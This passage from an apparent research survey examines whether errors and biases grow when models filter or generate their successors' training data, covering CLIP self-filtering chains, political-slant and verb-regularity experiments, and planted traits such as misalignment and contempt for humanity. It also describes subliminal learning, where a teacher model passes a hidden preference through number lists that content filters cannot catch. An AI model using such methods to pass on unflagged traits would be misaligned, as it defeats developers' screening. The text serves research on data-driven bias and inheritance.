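With 1,000 human labels and 9,000 model labels per round, a $\delta$ of 0.01 gives a limit of 0.10. So if a model overstates a group's share by one percentage point each round, the total overstatement cannot exceed ten points.

The formula follows from considering the long run. Suppose the model's bias has levelled off at $b$ above that of the human labels. Only a fraction $k/(m+k)$ of the training labels come from models, so the bias of the data is $bk/(m+k)$, and the next model adds at most $\delta$:

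$$b \leq \frac{k}{m+k}\,b + \delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad b \leq \delta\,\frac{m+k}{m}$$

Without any human labels, $m$ is zero and the bias has no limit.

The size of $\delta$ depends on how the model chooses its outputs. Taori and Hashimoto give the example of photographs of female health workers, where two-thirds are nurses, one-third are doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. A model that always gives the most probable label calls everyone a nurse, so $\delta$ is at least one-third, and the bound is useless when there are nine model labels for every human one. A model that samples labels in proportion to their probabilities calls two-thirds nurses and adds no bias. In their text experiments, toxicity and repetition increased over the rounds, but much less when the model sampled its words than when it searched for the most probable continuation.

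The bound assumes that the photographs keep coming from the same source and only the labels change. A quality filter violates this assumption because it changes which documents the next model is trained on. The bound therefore applies to a model that labels data for its successor but not to one that selects the documents.

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) describes a case in which the influence of earlier models disappears. Suppose a fraction $1-\lambda$ of each round's data is new human text and the rest comes from the latest model. If every successor learns its data perfectly, the difference between the model's probabilities and those of the human text shrinks by a factor of $\lambda$ per round. With 10% human text, the difference falls to a tenth of its original size in about 22 rounds. The human share can decline over time, as long as its sum over all rounds is infinite.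 *A Theoretical Perspective* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also finds that a constant share of real data is enough for convergence in transformers that learn from examples in their prompts.

A developer who keeps all the old data corrects an early model's errors much more slowly than one who replaces the old synthetic text each round, because the early models' text stays in the pool. If each round adds a batch of 10% human text and 90% model text to the pool, the difference after $t$ rounds is roughly proportional to $t^{-0.1}$. Halving it takes about a thousand times as many rounds, and reducing it to a tenth takes about ten billion times as many.

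Hardt doesn't include a step in which the model selects among documents, and adding one changes the result. With 10% new human text per round and no selection, the shares in the three-document example return to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 from any starting point. If the model also weights its own output by probability, a loop that starts from the original shares settles near 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01.

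## What happened when models filtered their own training data over several rounds?

In theory, repeated self-filtering can help or harm a model, and few experiments have tested which happens. In the closest one, four image-text models were trained in turn, each on data chosen by the previous one, and average test scores rose every round. But the gains shrank, and a model trained four times as long on unfiltered data did much better than the last of the four. In another experiment, a language model trained on its own answers for five rounds stayed about as accurate but became overconfident. Neither experiment measured whether a bias against some kind of content grew, and nobody appears to have published an experiment in which each model chose the next one's pretraining text.

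### Four models in a row

*Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (Nicolicioiu, Ghotra and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP models, which learn from web images and their captions. A CLIP model turns each image and each caption into a list of numbers, and training makes the two lists similar when the image and caption belong together. A filter can use that similarity as a score. A photograph of a dog should score high with the caption "our new puppy" and low with "IMG_0042".

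The researchers trained a first model on 11.49 million pairs from DataComp, a benchmark for comparing data-selection methods. That model scored every pair, and a second model was trained from scratch on the highest-scoring 30%. The second model then scored the whole pool to select the third model's data, and the third did the same for the fourth. Each model trained on 12.8 million pairs, counting repetitions, so the later models went through their smaller sets nearly four times. The table gives average scores on 38 tasks, such as classifying images. The ranges are one standard deviation over three training runs.

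| Training data | Pairs processed | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pool (first model) | 12.8 million | 13.5 ± 0.3 |
| 30% chosen by the first model | 12.8 million | 14.6 ± 0.4 |
| 30% chosen by the second model | 12.8 million | 15.4 ± 0.3 |
| 30% chosen by the third model | 12.8 million | 15.6 ± 0.3 |
| 30% chosen by OpenAI's larger CLIP model | 12.8 million | 15.8 ± 0.2 |
| Whole pool, longer training | 51.2 million | 18.4 ± 0.9 |

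The gains were 1.1, 0.8 and 0.2 points. The last gain could be due to chance, since the ranges overlap, and so could the fourth model's slightly lower score than the model that used OpenAI's filter. Nobody trained a model on a random 30% of the pairs, so it is unclear how much of the first gain came from choosing the right ones. The later gains are easier to interpret because the second, third and fourth models all trained on the same number of pairs. If the first model had done all the filtering, the score would have stayed at the second model's 14.6, so the rise to 15.6 is good evidence that updating the scorer helped.

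The four models in the chain together processed as many pairs as the single model with longer training, but the chain reached 15.6 and the single model 18.4. The chain also needed extra compute to score the pool three times. Nicolicioiu and colleagues acknowledge that starting again each round is wasteful, and they used the chain only to test whether the selected data was improving. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports a similar result for text, where the unfiltered pool beat every filtered version in the comparison when the model was large enough and trained for enough steps. Some of the benefit of filtering may therefore exist only when training is short.

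### Why rejected pairs stay in the pool

For practical use, Nicolicioiu and colleagues propose training a single model continuously. After every 12.8 million pairs, the model rescores the whole pool, and the top 30% get twice the weight of the rest until the next scoring. The selected pairs then supply about 46% of the training data, so more than half still comes from the other pairs.

Low-scoring pairs stay in the training data because an early model can't distinguish a difficult pair from a bad one. Suppose a caption correctly names a rare musical instrument. A model that hasn't learned the name will give the pair a low score, as it would if the caption were wrong. If the pair stays in the training data, the model can learn the name and select the pair in a later round. The four-model chain also rescored every pair each round, but the next model didn't train on the rejected pairs, so it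 would have had to learn the name elsewhere. Young's proposal removes rejected documents permanently.

The researchers tested this method in longer runs of 102.4 million pairs. The table includes ImageNet, an image classification test, because its results varied much less between runs.

| Training data | Average over 38 tasks | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 19.0 ± 1.1 | 9.0 ± 0.1 |
| Only the 30% chosen by OpenAI's model | 17.3 ± 0.9 | 7.3 ± 0.2 |
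| OpenAI's 30% mixed with all data | 19.6 ± 1.1 | 9.8 ± 0.0 |
| Self-filtering, updated during training | 19.2 ± 1.1 | 9.6 ± 0.1 |
| Final self-filtered mix, used from the start | 19.7 ± 0.9 | 9.9 ± 0.1 |

Training only on OpenAI's selection had given the best result among the short runs, but it gave the worst here. The model went through the same 3.4 million pairs about 30 times and never trained on anything the filter had rejected. The ranges for the other four averages overlap, so they don't show which mix is best. But all three mixes clearly beat the unfiltered data on ImageNet.

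The final mix did slightly better than the changing mixes that led to it, which suggests that the benefit came from the data and not from its order. But producing that mix took a complete earlier training run, which the comparison doesn't include.

A self-filtered model could also choose pairs from a pool it had never trained on. A new model trained on 12.8 million new pairs with this selection mixed in scored 8.6 on ImageNet, compared with 8.1 when OpenAI's selection was mixed in the same way and 7.4 with no filter. The scorer had therefore learned something general about good pairs rather than just memorising its own pool.

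### What the average scores leave out

These scores don't show which pairs the models rejected, and Nicolicioiu and colleagues did not report what share of pairs the models kept for any language, region or group of people. They warn that a model that selects its own data tends to choose examples that confirm what it has already learned. They expect mixing in the full pool to reduce this problem but not remove it.

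An audit of OpenAI's filter suggests what such averages can hide. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) applied the filter to the same DataComp pool with the same 30% cut-off. The filter kept 48% of the pairs with English captions, which made up 35.5% of the sample, so their share after filtering would be about 57%. This is unsurprising, since OpenAI had trained the model on English captions. The filter also kept fewer captions with terms such as "lesbian" or "transgender" than captions with other identity terms.

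Hong and colleagues used a commercial program to guess the gender of the person in each image with a single face. Images labelled male outnumbered those labelled female by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterwards, so the filter kept images labelled female at about 0.87 times the rate of those labelled male. They call this "exclusion amplification", because a group that was already less common lost a larger share of its images. The result comes from one filter applied once, so it doesn't establish that a scorer's error grows in the next scorer. The researchers also point out that the program's guesses are unreliable for some groups.

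The self-filtered mix matched OpenAI's mix on average, but the two could have kept very different captions. The first self-trained scorer learned from a pool of mostly non-English captions, so it may have treated languages more evenly than OpenAI's model did. Counting the captions each model in the chain kept in each language would show whether it did, and whether the gap between languages' keep rates grew from round to round.

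### Five rounds of training on a model's own answers

*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque, 2026) describes an experiment in which a language model wrote its own training data. Qwen3-1.7B answered 3,000 factual questions, and the researchers fine-tuned it on those answers without checking whether they were correct. They repeated this for five rounds, then compared the models on 600 multiple-choice questions. The results below are averages over three runs unless stated otherwise.

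Accuracy hardly changed, falling from 0.573 to 0.567. Confidence was harder to measure because the original model was already far too confident, averaging 0.963. So Sumit and colleagues rescaled its confidence to match its accuracy and applied the same rescaling to the final model. After five rounds, the model's average rescaled confidence was 0.049 above its accuracy.

Accuracy also fell among the fifth of answers the model was most confident about, from 86.7% to 80% (104 to 96 correct out of 120). If a filter had kept only this fifth, 20% of the answers it kept would have been wrong, up from 13%. An equal rise in confidence for every answer would not explain the fall, because the same answers would have stayed in the top fifth. The model had become worse at placing correct answers in the top fifth, although it ranked the answers as a whole about as well as before.

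Training on one's own output doesn't have to increase confidence. Let $p_\theta(y)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to an answer $y$. Training on $y$ pushes the weights in the direction $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)$, which makes $y$ more probable. If the model draws its answers from exactly these probabilities, the average push is

$$\sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y) = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

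The pushes cancel because the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.96 and another 0.04. Drawing the first token pushes its score up in proportion to 0.04, and drawing the second pushes the first token's score down in proportion to 0.96. In 100 typical draws, the 96 small pushes up and the 4 large pushes down each total 3.84. A single batch can still move the model by chance, but there is no steady trend towards higher confidence.

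The experiment departed from this ideal in two ways. First, the model wrote its answers with top-p sampling, a common method that draws only from the most probable tokens that together reach a set probability, here 95%. In the example, only the first token would remain, so all 100 draws would push its score up. In the experiment, one token had at least 95% of the probability at 73% of the steps in the first round and at 90% after five rounds. As the model became more confident, the sampling therefore excluded more alternatives, which raised its confidence further.

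Second, the researchers trained the model on each answer twice. By the second pass, the model had already moved towards that answer, so the answer was no longer a fresh draw from its current probabilities. Over four rounds of standard training, the entropy of the model's output, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are, fell by 60%. The model kept about 80% of its entropy per round in the standard loop, 86% without truncation and 94% with a single pass, so the repetition had a larger effect than truncation. Without truncation and with a single pass, entropy stayed flat, as the argument predicts, though the researchers tried this combination only once. The model from that run was underconfident by 0.073 on the multiple-choice questions. The argument is about the text a model generates, and it doesn't guarantee well-judged confidence on a different kind of task.

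Sumit and colleagues also tried a simple self-filter, which kept the half of the answers in which the model was more confident. After five rounds, confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.046. When they kept a random half instead and trained for the same number of steps, confidence was 0.003 below accuracy. Accuracy with the filter was 0.562, about the same as without it. The overconfidence fits the explanation, because the filter removes many of the less probable answers, whose effect on training would have balanced that of the others. But the evidence is weak, because they ran the confidence filter only once, and the results for the random half had a standard deviation of 0.021 across three runs. The result also doesn't contradict the theorem by Fu and colleagues, which concerns collapse, not overconfidence.

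Replacing half of the model's answers with the dataset's reference answers had the opposite effect on confidence, which ended 0.190 below accuracy. But among the most confident fifth, accuracy was 0.881, slightly higher than at the start. A filter that kept the top fifth would have worked better with this model than with the one from the standard loop, even though this model's stated confidence was further from its accuracy.

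### The nearest experiments on text

A direct test for pretraining would have each language model filter the corpus used to train the next one from scratch. No one seems to have published such a test.

The closest example of models repeatedly filtering their own training data comes from fine-tuning. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) started with 3,200 human-written pairs of instructions and answers and about 502,000 passages from the web. One model wrote an instruction that each passage might answer. A second model, fine-tuned on the human-written pairs, then rated each new pair on a five-point scale. The researchers fine-tuned a new model on the best of these and the human-written pairs, then used it to rate the whole pool again and select training data for the next model.

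In this experiment, one of the researchers checked the model's scoring by labelling 250 pairs as good or bad. Judged by those labels, the model identified the good pairs with higher precision and recall after one update than before it. The human examples stayed in the training data throughout, which may have helped. The check measured only overall quality, so it could have missed a growing error on some kinds of text.

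*DoReMi* (2023) used repeated rounds to decide how much text to take from each source, such as Wikipedia or web pages. In each round, a small model trained on the previous proportions served as the reference for choosing new ones. On one dataset, the proportions settled after three rounds, but that doesn't show that they were good. The method can't reject one page while keeping another from the same source.

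### Scorers that change during training

A developer can also update the scorer while a single model is still training. In *MATES*, Yu, Das and Xiong (2024) paused training every 10,000 steps, tried single training steps on sample pages, and measured how each one changed the model's loss on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. They trained a small second model to predict these changes and used it to select the next stage's data from the web corpus C4. A model with 410 million parameters trained this way averaged 45.8% accuracy on nine tasks, compared with 44.5% for one trained on the same amount of randomly selected text. For models with a billion parameters, the averages were 47.5% and 46.4%.

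Which text helped the model most changed as it learned. A Wikipedia passage about American football ranked second in usefulness among 80,000 samples after 20,000 training steps, but about 23,000th after 30,000 steps. Some of this drop may be noise, since one page has little effect on a model, but scorers that the researchers never updated also predicted the later measurements less well. Low usefulness at one stage can therefore be a poor reason to remove a page permanently.

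*DAiSy* (Fan and Jaggi, 2026) tested a method that needs less compute, in which the scorer learns from the training steps. It favours documents whose effect on the model's weights would also improve performance on a set of target examples. In one experiment, the target was a set of exam questions balanced across six languages, and the pool was about 50% Chinese. The scorer raised the Chinese share to about 80% of the training text, and the model became worse at predicting held-out text in the other five languages. Average benchmark accuracy was about the same as with random selection, so it would not have revealed the problem.

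Updating alone doesn't explain this imbalance. When Fan and Jaggi used high-quality web pages as the target instead, the same method chose only about 25% Chinese text. A fixed scorer based on similarity to the same pages chose almost no Chinese text. Each result comes from a single run.

Another of their experiments supports rescoring. They limited the pool to 10 billion tokens and varied how much weight the scorer gave to its past observations. Scorers that gave them a lot of weight kept choosing the same documents until the model began to overfit, but later switched to documents it hadn't used. The fixed scorer never recovered. Giving past observations less weight avoided most of the problem, though giving them almost none made the relevance scores less accurate.

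The extra computation can cancel the benefit of updating. When Fan and Jaggi ran *MATES* with a model of 124 million parameters, it beat random selection given the same amount of text but did worse given the same GPU time. *OPUS* (2026), which selects text at every training step, also did worse given the same GPU time. The extra computation may matter less for larger models, because scoring is a smaller part of their total computation.

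### What a test on text would need

The image results may not apply to text. A CLIP score measures how well an image and its caption match, so an unusual pair can still score well. A perplexity score is computed from the page alone, and an unusual page can score badly simply because it is unusual. Researchers would have to run the chain on text to find out whether the results hold there.

Researchers could start with small models and a fixed pool of web pages. The first model would train on the whole pool and score every page, and each later model would train from scratch on the 30% that its predecessor selected. Perplexity would be the practical score because small models can't reliably follow a rubric. It would make sense to select pages from the middle of the ranking, since Marion and colleagues got their worst results from the lowest-perplexity text.

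Another model should train on a random 30% of the text, to separate the effect of selection from the effect of having less text. The second model in the chain already serves as a control for updating the scorer, because it trains on the first model's selection. If later models do better or worse than the second, the difference comes from the newer scorers.

The researchers would also need a standard that none of the scorers influenced. Without one, the test could repeat the scorers' errors, the problem that Hartmann and colleagues describe with Perspective API. Readers could set the standard by rating a sample of pages before the experiment, under the same conditions as in an audit of discarded text.

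With these ratings, the researchers could calculate each model's retention ratio for good pages in a dialect and track it across rounds. A falling ratio would mean that the error had grown. Every model would have to score the same full pool, since a change in the pages could also change the ratio.

Detecting small changes would require large samples. With 2,000 good dialect pages, a keep rate of 15% has a standard error of 0.8 percentage points. A fall to 12% would be detectable, but a fall to 14% could easily be chance. Having every model score the same pages would make the comparison more precise.

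A single chain would not be enough, however many pages it scored, because changing only the random seed usually made the growth of a trait disappear in the fine-tuning experiments of *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026). Five independent chains of four models, each with its own random-selection control, would require 25 small models. Each chain should also be compared with one model trained on the unfiltered pool using the chain's entire training budget, since that method performed best by nearly three points in the image experiment.

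## Do biases grow when models train on text written by earlier models?

Models trained on an earlier model's text often take on its biases, but those biases don't reliably grow from round to round. Political slant in GPT-2 grew for six rounds and then levelled off, and a preference for regular verb forms grew for ten rounds in two newer models. In a broader set of experiments, seven planted traits mostly persisted or faded. The outcome depends on the human data, how much of it remains in each round, and whether each model starts from the original weights or its predecessor's.

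### Inheritance, growth and collapse

Like a scorer's errors, a bias in what a model writes can persist or grow. Suppose a model learns from an even split of left, centre and right news articles, but 45% of the articles it writes lean right. If a successor trained on those articles also writes 45% that lean right, it has inherited the bias, and if the share rises to 55%, the bias has grown. Quality can decline without the bias growing, for example if the successor's articles break down into repeated fragments while the share stays at 45%.

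Researchers first studied the loss of quality and variety. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models trained repeatedly on their predecessors' output lose rare content and eventually misrepresent the original data, a process called model collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that developers can avoid this by adding synthetic text to the human text instead of replacing it. If each round adds as much synthetic text as there was human text at the start, the human share falls to a half, then a third, then a quarter, but all the human text stays in the training data, so rare content remains available. Keeping the human text doesn't necessarily remove a bias, which may come from the model or from the human text itself.

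### Political slant in GPT-2

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, tested for bias growth and model collapse together. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 US political articles, 506 each from outlets rated left, centre and right. They then split each article into 64-token blocks and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. They trained the next model only on these continuations and repeated the process for ten rounds. A classifier trained on other articles from the same period labelled the political slant of the output.

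GPT-2 had a slant before the experiment, with 46.8% of its articles leaning right, 47.9% in the centre and about 5% leaning left. After fine-tuning on the balanced articles, 53.7% leaned right. That share reached 67.6% in the sixth round and then levelled off.

Some of this rise may have come from the model generating text deterministically, which by Taori and Hashimoto's theory can add more bias than sampling does. The classifier was accurate on human articles, but its labels may mean little by the tenth round, when the generated text was largely incoherent. The researchers also followed one article through the rounds and found that its wording moved to the right, with "illegal immigrants" replacing "undocumented immigrants". But even the first generated version repeated the same sentence several times.

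This repetition lowered the perplexity of the generated articles as they got worse, so a filter that kept low-perplexity text would have favoured the least readable ones.

The outcome changed when Wang and colleagues kept 10% of the human-written articles in each round, or kept all the earlier training data. The text stayed readable, and after ten rounds about 42% of articles leaned right, a smaller share than at the start.

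Wang and colleagues ran another chain, starting from 1,518 centre articles, to separate bias from collapse. Keeping 10% real articles in each round again prevented collapse, but the share of centre articles still rose from 72.9% to 88.2%. They conclude that a bias can grow without a loss of quality. The slant grew relative to the first model, but all the human articles in this chain came from centre outlets, so the later models were closer to the human data than the first one was. The real articles in each round also pushed the models towards the centre.

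The researchers also looked for separate causes of slant and text quality changes inside the network. Across 66 fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, they compared both with changes in the weights of 9,216 neurons. Weight changes in 3,243 neurons correlated significantly with slant, 1,033 with quality, and 389 with both. Two unrelated groups of these sizes would share about 364 neurons by chance, so the result is consistent with separate causes. The evidence is weak, however, because about 460 of the 9,216 neurons would pass a 5% significance test even if none had any real connection to the measure being tested.

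### Verbs become more regular

*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* provides a clearer case of growth. In each of ten rounds, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 or Mistral model wrote 50,000 passages. Each new model started from the same base model and was trained only on the previous model's passages. The researchers ran five of these chains in each condition.

Each round's text was scored by how often it used regular forms for a fixed set of 200 verbs. The human starting text scored 0.62, almost the same as other human collections (0.61), and the score rose steadily to 0.87 by the tenth round. The score also rose in German, from 0.48 to 0.70, and in Turkish, from 0.71 to 0.91. Rare irregular verbs changed first. "Wringed" had replaced "wrung" by the third round, whereas "went" still appeared in 94% of the appropriate places in the tenth.

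Rare sentence patterns also lost more diversity than common ones. The researchers tracked 50 patterns and measured their diversity by entropy. The rarest quarter kept 32% of its original diversity, while the most common quarter kept 88%. Patterns that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions or "it was Mary who called", lasted about four rounds on average, compared with almost nine for basic sentence structures.

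A quality filter slowed these changes. A larger Llama 2 model scored each passage on whether its statements were consistent and how well it supported question answering and summarising, and the researchers kept the best 70%. Regularity then rose only to 0.71. The benefit didn't come from training on less text. On a measure of how systematically sentence structure reflects meaning, keeping a random 70% gave 0.33 after ten rounds, about the same as no filter (0.31), while the quality filter gave 0.48. The benefit remained with a scorer from a different model family, so it didn't depend on using a Llama model to judge Llama's text.

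These chains contained no new human text after the start. The models also sampled with settings that favour common words, and strengthening those settings made the changes happen sooner. The experiment therefore shows how a preference can grow when little limits it. Change should be slower when developers add human text each round.

### Seven planted traits

Social and behavioural traits gave a different result in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further.) The researchers trained models to show one of seven traits: a mystical "bliss", misalignment (here including reckless advice), hopelessness, superstitious optimism, sycophancy, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, or contempt for humanity. Each model then wrote training data for the next. GPT-4o-mini scored how strongly each model showed the trait, from 1 to 100, and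 the researchers counted a trait as amplified if

$$\max_{j \geq 4}\,\big[s(M_j) - s(M_{\text{seed}})\big] \geq 15$$

where $s(M_j)$ is the score in round $j$ and $s(M_{\text{seed}})$ is the score of the model with the planted trait.

The first of three training methods was ordinary fine-tuning on answers to questions about personal dilemmas. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model had learned from 24 examples and each successor from 30 or 40 answers. When the first model had learned from 26 examples, the trait almost disappeared by the sixth round. More data made traits more stable but didn't make them grow, and the bliss trait persisted for 20 rounds in some runs.

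The second method trained base models on free-form documents to imitate pretraining on a small scale. Traits grew in only 12 of 270 runs. When traits grew under either of these methods, the text usually became less coherent, and one superstitious model eventually replied mostly in lucky emojis.

The trait grew reliably only with the third method, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The chosen answers came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model, to imitate users who always prefer the newest version. The two answers are then likely to differ mainly in the trait, so each round pushes the model further towards it. The trait grew when each round continued from the previous round's weights, but this growth mostly disappeared when every round restarted from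 the original model.

These results are good evidence against the idea that any bias a model has will grow if it trains on its own text. They are weaker evidence about subtle biases, because a trait that rose by 10 points would not count as amplified, and a vivid persona may behave differently from a slight tendency to describe one group less favourably.

### Generated pictures

Experiments with images also found no general growth in bias. In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* (2024), Chen, Hirota and colleagues replaced between 20% and 100% of almost 2.8 million captioned web images with pictures that Stable Diffusion generated from the same captions, then trained an image-text model on each mixture. Biases related to gender, ethnicity, age and skin tone increased in some tests and decreased in others.

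Chen and colleagues suggest that the original photographs may already have had the same biases as the generator, so replacing them made little difference. They also suggest that blurred faces in the generated pictures gave the models less to learn about people's appearance. Any reduction in bias caused by the blurring could disappear with a better generator. The experiment covered only one round, and the captions never changed, so the generator did not influence which subjects appeared in the data.

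Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Will the Inclusion of Generated Data Amplify Bias Across Generations*, retrained the generator as well, for up to ten rounds. The training data kept the original pictures and added pictures from at most three rounds of generators. One variant used a form of self-filtering, in which a CLIP model and the previous round's classifier removed the generated pictures they were least certain about. They compared accuracy between subgroups, such as digits in different colours, and report varied effects on bias.

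### A single round can pass on a bias

Models can inherit bias without a long chain of earlier models. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B write biased training data, then fine-tuned the same model on a mix of that data and human data, with the synthetic share ranging from 5% to 50%. The gender experiments used 3,600 generated biographies of people in six professions. Some prompts asked for explicit contrasts between men and women, others referred to gender only indirectly, and a neutral prompt left it out.

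The model became better at identifying men's professions from their biographies and worse at identifying women's, with every type of prompt and every share of synthetic data. It also recommended higher salaries for both men and women, but the increase was larger for men with most prompts. Llama had written more biographies of women than of men for five of the six professions when given the neutral prompt, so a developer who only counted how often women appeared in the synthetic data would not have expected this result.

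Li and colleagues then ran several rounds with the neutral prompt, keeping half the training data human-written. Recommended salaries rose for men and fell for women, and the model eventually became worse at classifying both groups' biographies. Bias thus grew despite the human data, although under Taori and Hashimoto's assumptions the total increase could not exceed twice the largest increase in a single round.

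The direction reversed with GPT-4o-mini. When Li and colleagues replaced half of 89,600 human biographies with biased synthetic ones, recommended salaries fell for men and rose for women. They suspect, but did not test, that the model's earlier fairness training had made it favour underrepresented groups and that the new data strengthened this tendency.

They also tried three remedies, and none worked in every case:

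- Putting a warning before each synthetic text that it might contain bias worked best for simple tasks, and better for gender bias than for cultural bias.
- Replacing words that identify a group with a blank helped most when synthetic data made up only 5% of the total and the bias was explicit.
- Adding a penalty during training for differences between human and synthetic data worked best for classification and other tasks that rely on broad patterns.

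The penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}[\phi(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{synthetic}}[\phi(x,y)]\big)^2$$

where $\phi(x,y)$ is the list of numbers with which the model represents a question and its answer. It compares only averages. If half the synthetic biographies exaggerated a trait and the other half understated it by the same amount, the penalty could be zero even though no single biography resembled the human ones.

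### A preference for cats in lists of numbers

Blanking out words works only if the bias is visible in the text. Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can also pick up a bias that isn't visible in its training text, which they called subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. A developer instructs a "teacher" model to love cats and has it continue lists of random numbers. A program discards any output that contains anything except numbers. A "student" model then trains on the remaining lists. It starts from the same base model as the teacher but isn't given the instruction. The student often answers "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

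*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes an explanation. The instruction shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student can predict those numbers better by learning a similar shift, which also changes its answers about animals. In a test with ten traits, adding such a shift to a model improved its predictions most reliably on text that the same model had written. This fits Cloud and colleagues' report that teacher and student must share a base model, although Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models.

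Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Many of these experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by leaving the original weights alone and training a small addition to them. The rank of the addition limits how many directions it can change the model in. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. In one test, a student model whose teacher favored wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but in only 12.9% without a system prompt. The figure before training was 8.9%.

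Feng and colleagues dispute the title's claim. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the lowest LoRA ranks had the strongest transfer. With 25,800 lists from a teacher that favoured cats, a student with a rank-1 addition named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trained. Full training could also transfer the preference if the student trained on far more lists. The effect is therefore not limited to LoRA, though it depends heavily on the training method.

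Developers who screen synthetic text can't catch every inherited bias with a content filter. A list of numbers contains nothing that a banned-word list or an LLM judge would flag, and removing every mention of cats would change nothing. Developers would also need to know which model wrote each text and whether that model shares a base with the one they are training, and they would need to test the trained model's behaviour as well as its data. The risk is greatest when a developer fine-tunes a model on text from another version of the same model. The effect should be much weaker in a new model trained from scratch, because it does not share its predecessor's starting weights.

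### What determines the direction

The same training procedure can increase one bias and reduce another. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) varied the human data but kept the procedure the same. In each of 20 generations, they fine-tuned a fresh base model with 1 to 2 billion parameters on posts from a growing pool, then added the model's output and new human posts to the pool.

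One experiment on political slant used tweets by US senators and varied the proportion from the left and right. Output became increasingly moderate when the tweets were strongly left-wing or strongly right-wing. A moderate left-wing slant grew, and a moderate right-wing slant turned into a left-wing one.

A single rule could produce all of these results, even though they look inconsistent. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose slant is measured from $-1$ (far left) to $+1$ (far right), and repeated training moves the average slant halfway towards a fixed point at $-0.2$.

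| Slant of the human data | Slant after training | Change |
|---|---|---|
| $-0.8$ | $-0.5$ | Shrinks |
| $-0.1$ | $-0.15$ | Grows |
| $+0.1$ | $-0.05$ | Reverses |
| $+0.8$ | $+0.3$ | Shrinks |

This resembles the iterated-learning theory, in which a chain moves towards a fixed point set by the learners' own tendencies, wherever it starts. Whether researchers find that bias grows may therefore depend on which side of the fixed point their starting data lies. Judging by the individual tweets, the average seems to have moved because neutral tweets gradually replaced extreme ones from both sides. An LLM judge assigned the slant scores, so a bias in the judge could have shifted the apparent fixed point.

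The share of synthetic data mattered too. In a collection of ordinary tweets, quality and diversity hardly changed when one-sixteenth of each round's new posts were synthetic. The losses grew as the synthetic share rose to a half, but grew little more above that. In other collections, including one of Reddit posts, quality and diversity fell little at any share.

To find out why, Kovač and colleagues ran 1,600 chains on 800 groups of similar texts. Losses tended to be larger when the human texts had a varied vocabulary, and smaller when the texts were high-quality or covered varied subjects. These are correlations, so changing a collection's vocabulary might not change the outcome. When they trained models on tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia together, the properties of one source rarely predicted changes in another. A developer who checked only encyclopedic text could therefore miss a loss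 in informal writing.

The table compares the designs. "Human data" means human-made data in the rounds after the first, or in the only round.

| Study | Models | Rounds | Human data | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-2 | 10 | None in the main chain | Right-leaning slant grew, then levelled off |
| *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* | Llama 2 and Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 10 | None | Regular verb forms increased |
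| *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* | Qwen3 and Llama 3.2, 1–32 billion | Up to 20 | None | Traits mostly persisted or faded, except with continued DPO |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Several | Half | Gender gap in salaries grew |
| Kovač and colleagues | Four models, 1–2 billion | 20 | Varied | Slant shrank, grew or reversed |
| Chen and colleagues | Image-text and captioning models | 1 | 0–100% | Mixed |
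| Zhang and colleagues | Image generators and classifiers | 4 or 10 | Original pictures kept | Varied |
| Feng and colleagues | Students sharing the teacher's base model | 1 | None | Trait passed on, depending on training method |

The effect of model size is unclear because the studies differ in too many other ways for a fair comparison. Bias grew clearly in GPT-2, the smallest language model in the table. Preferences also grew in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, but traits mostly did not grow in models of up to 32 billion. A direct test would use the same data, bias and number of rounds for several sizes from one model family.

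All the language-model studies fine-tuned models that had already learned from a huge amount of human writing, and none pretrained a successor from scratch on its predecessor's text. If each round restarts from such a model, the model's original tendencies return, which may limit the growth of biases or, as with the verbs, produce it. If each round continues from the previous weights, small changes can add up. In the DPO experiments, which compared the two arrangements directly, biases grew reliably only with continued training. Pretraining from scratch would remove the influence of the earlier weights but give the synthetic text much more influence, so its effect on biases could go either way.

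### Changes inside the model

Most of these studies measure only what a model writes or how well it performs. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) examined models' internal activity. They trained Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B for five rounds on each model's own text, starting each round from the previous round's weights. They also trained matching models on fresh human text for just as long.

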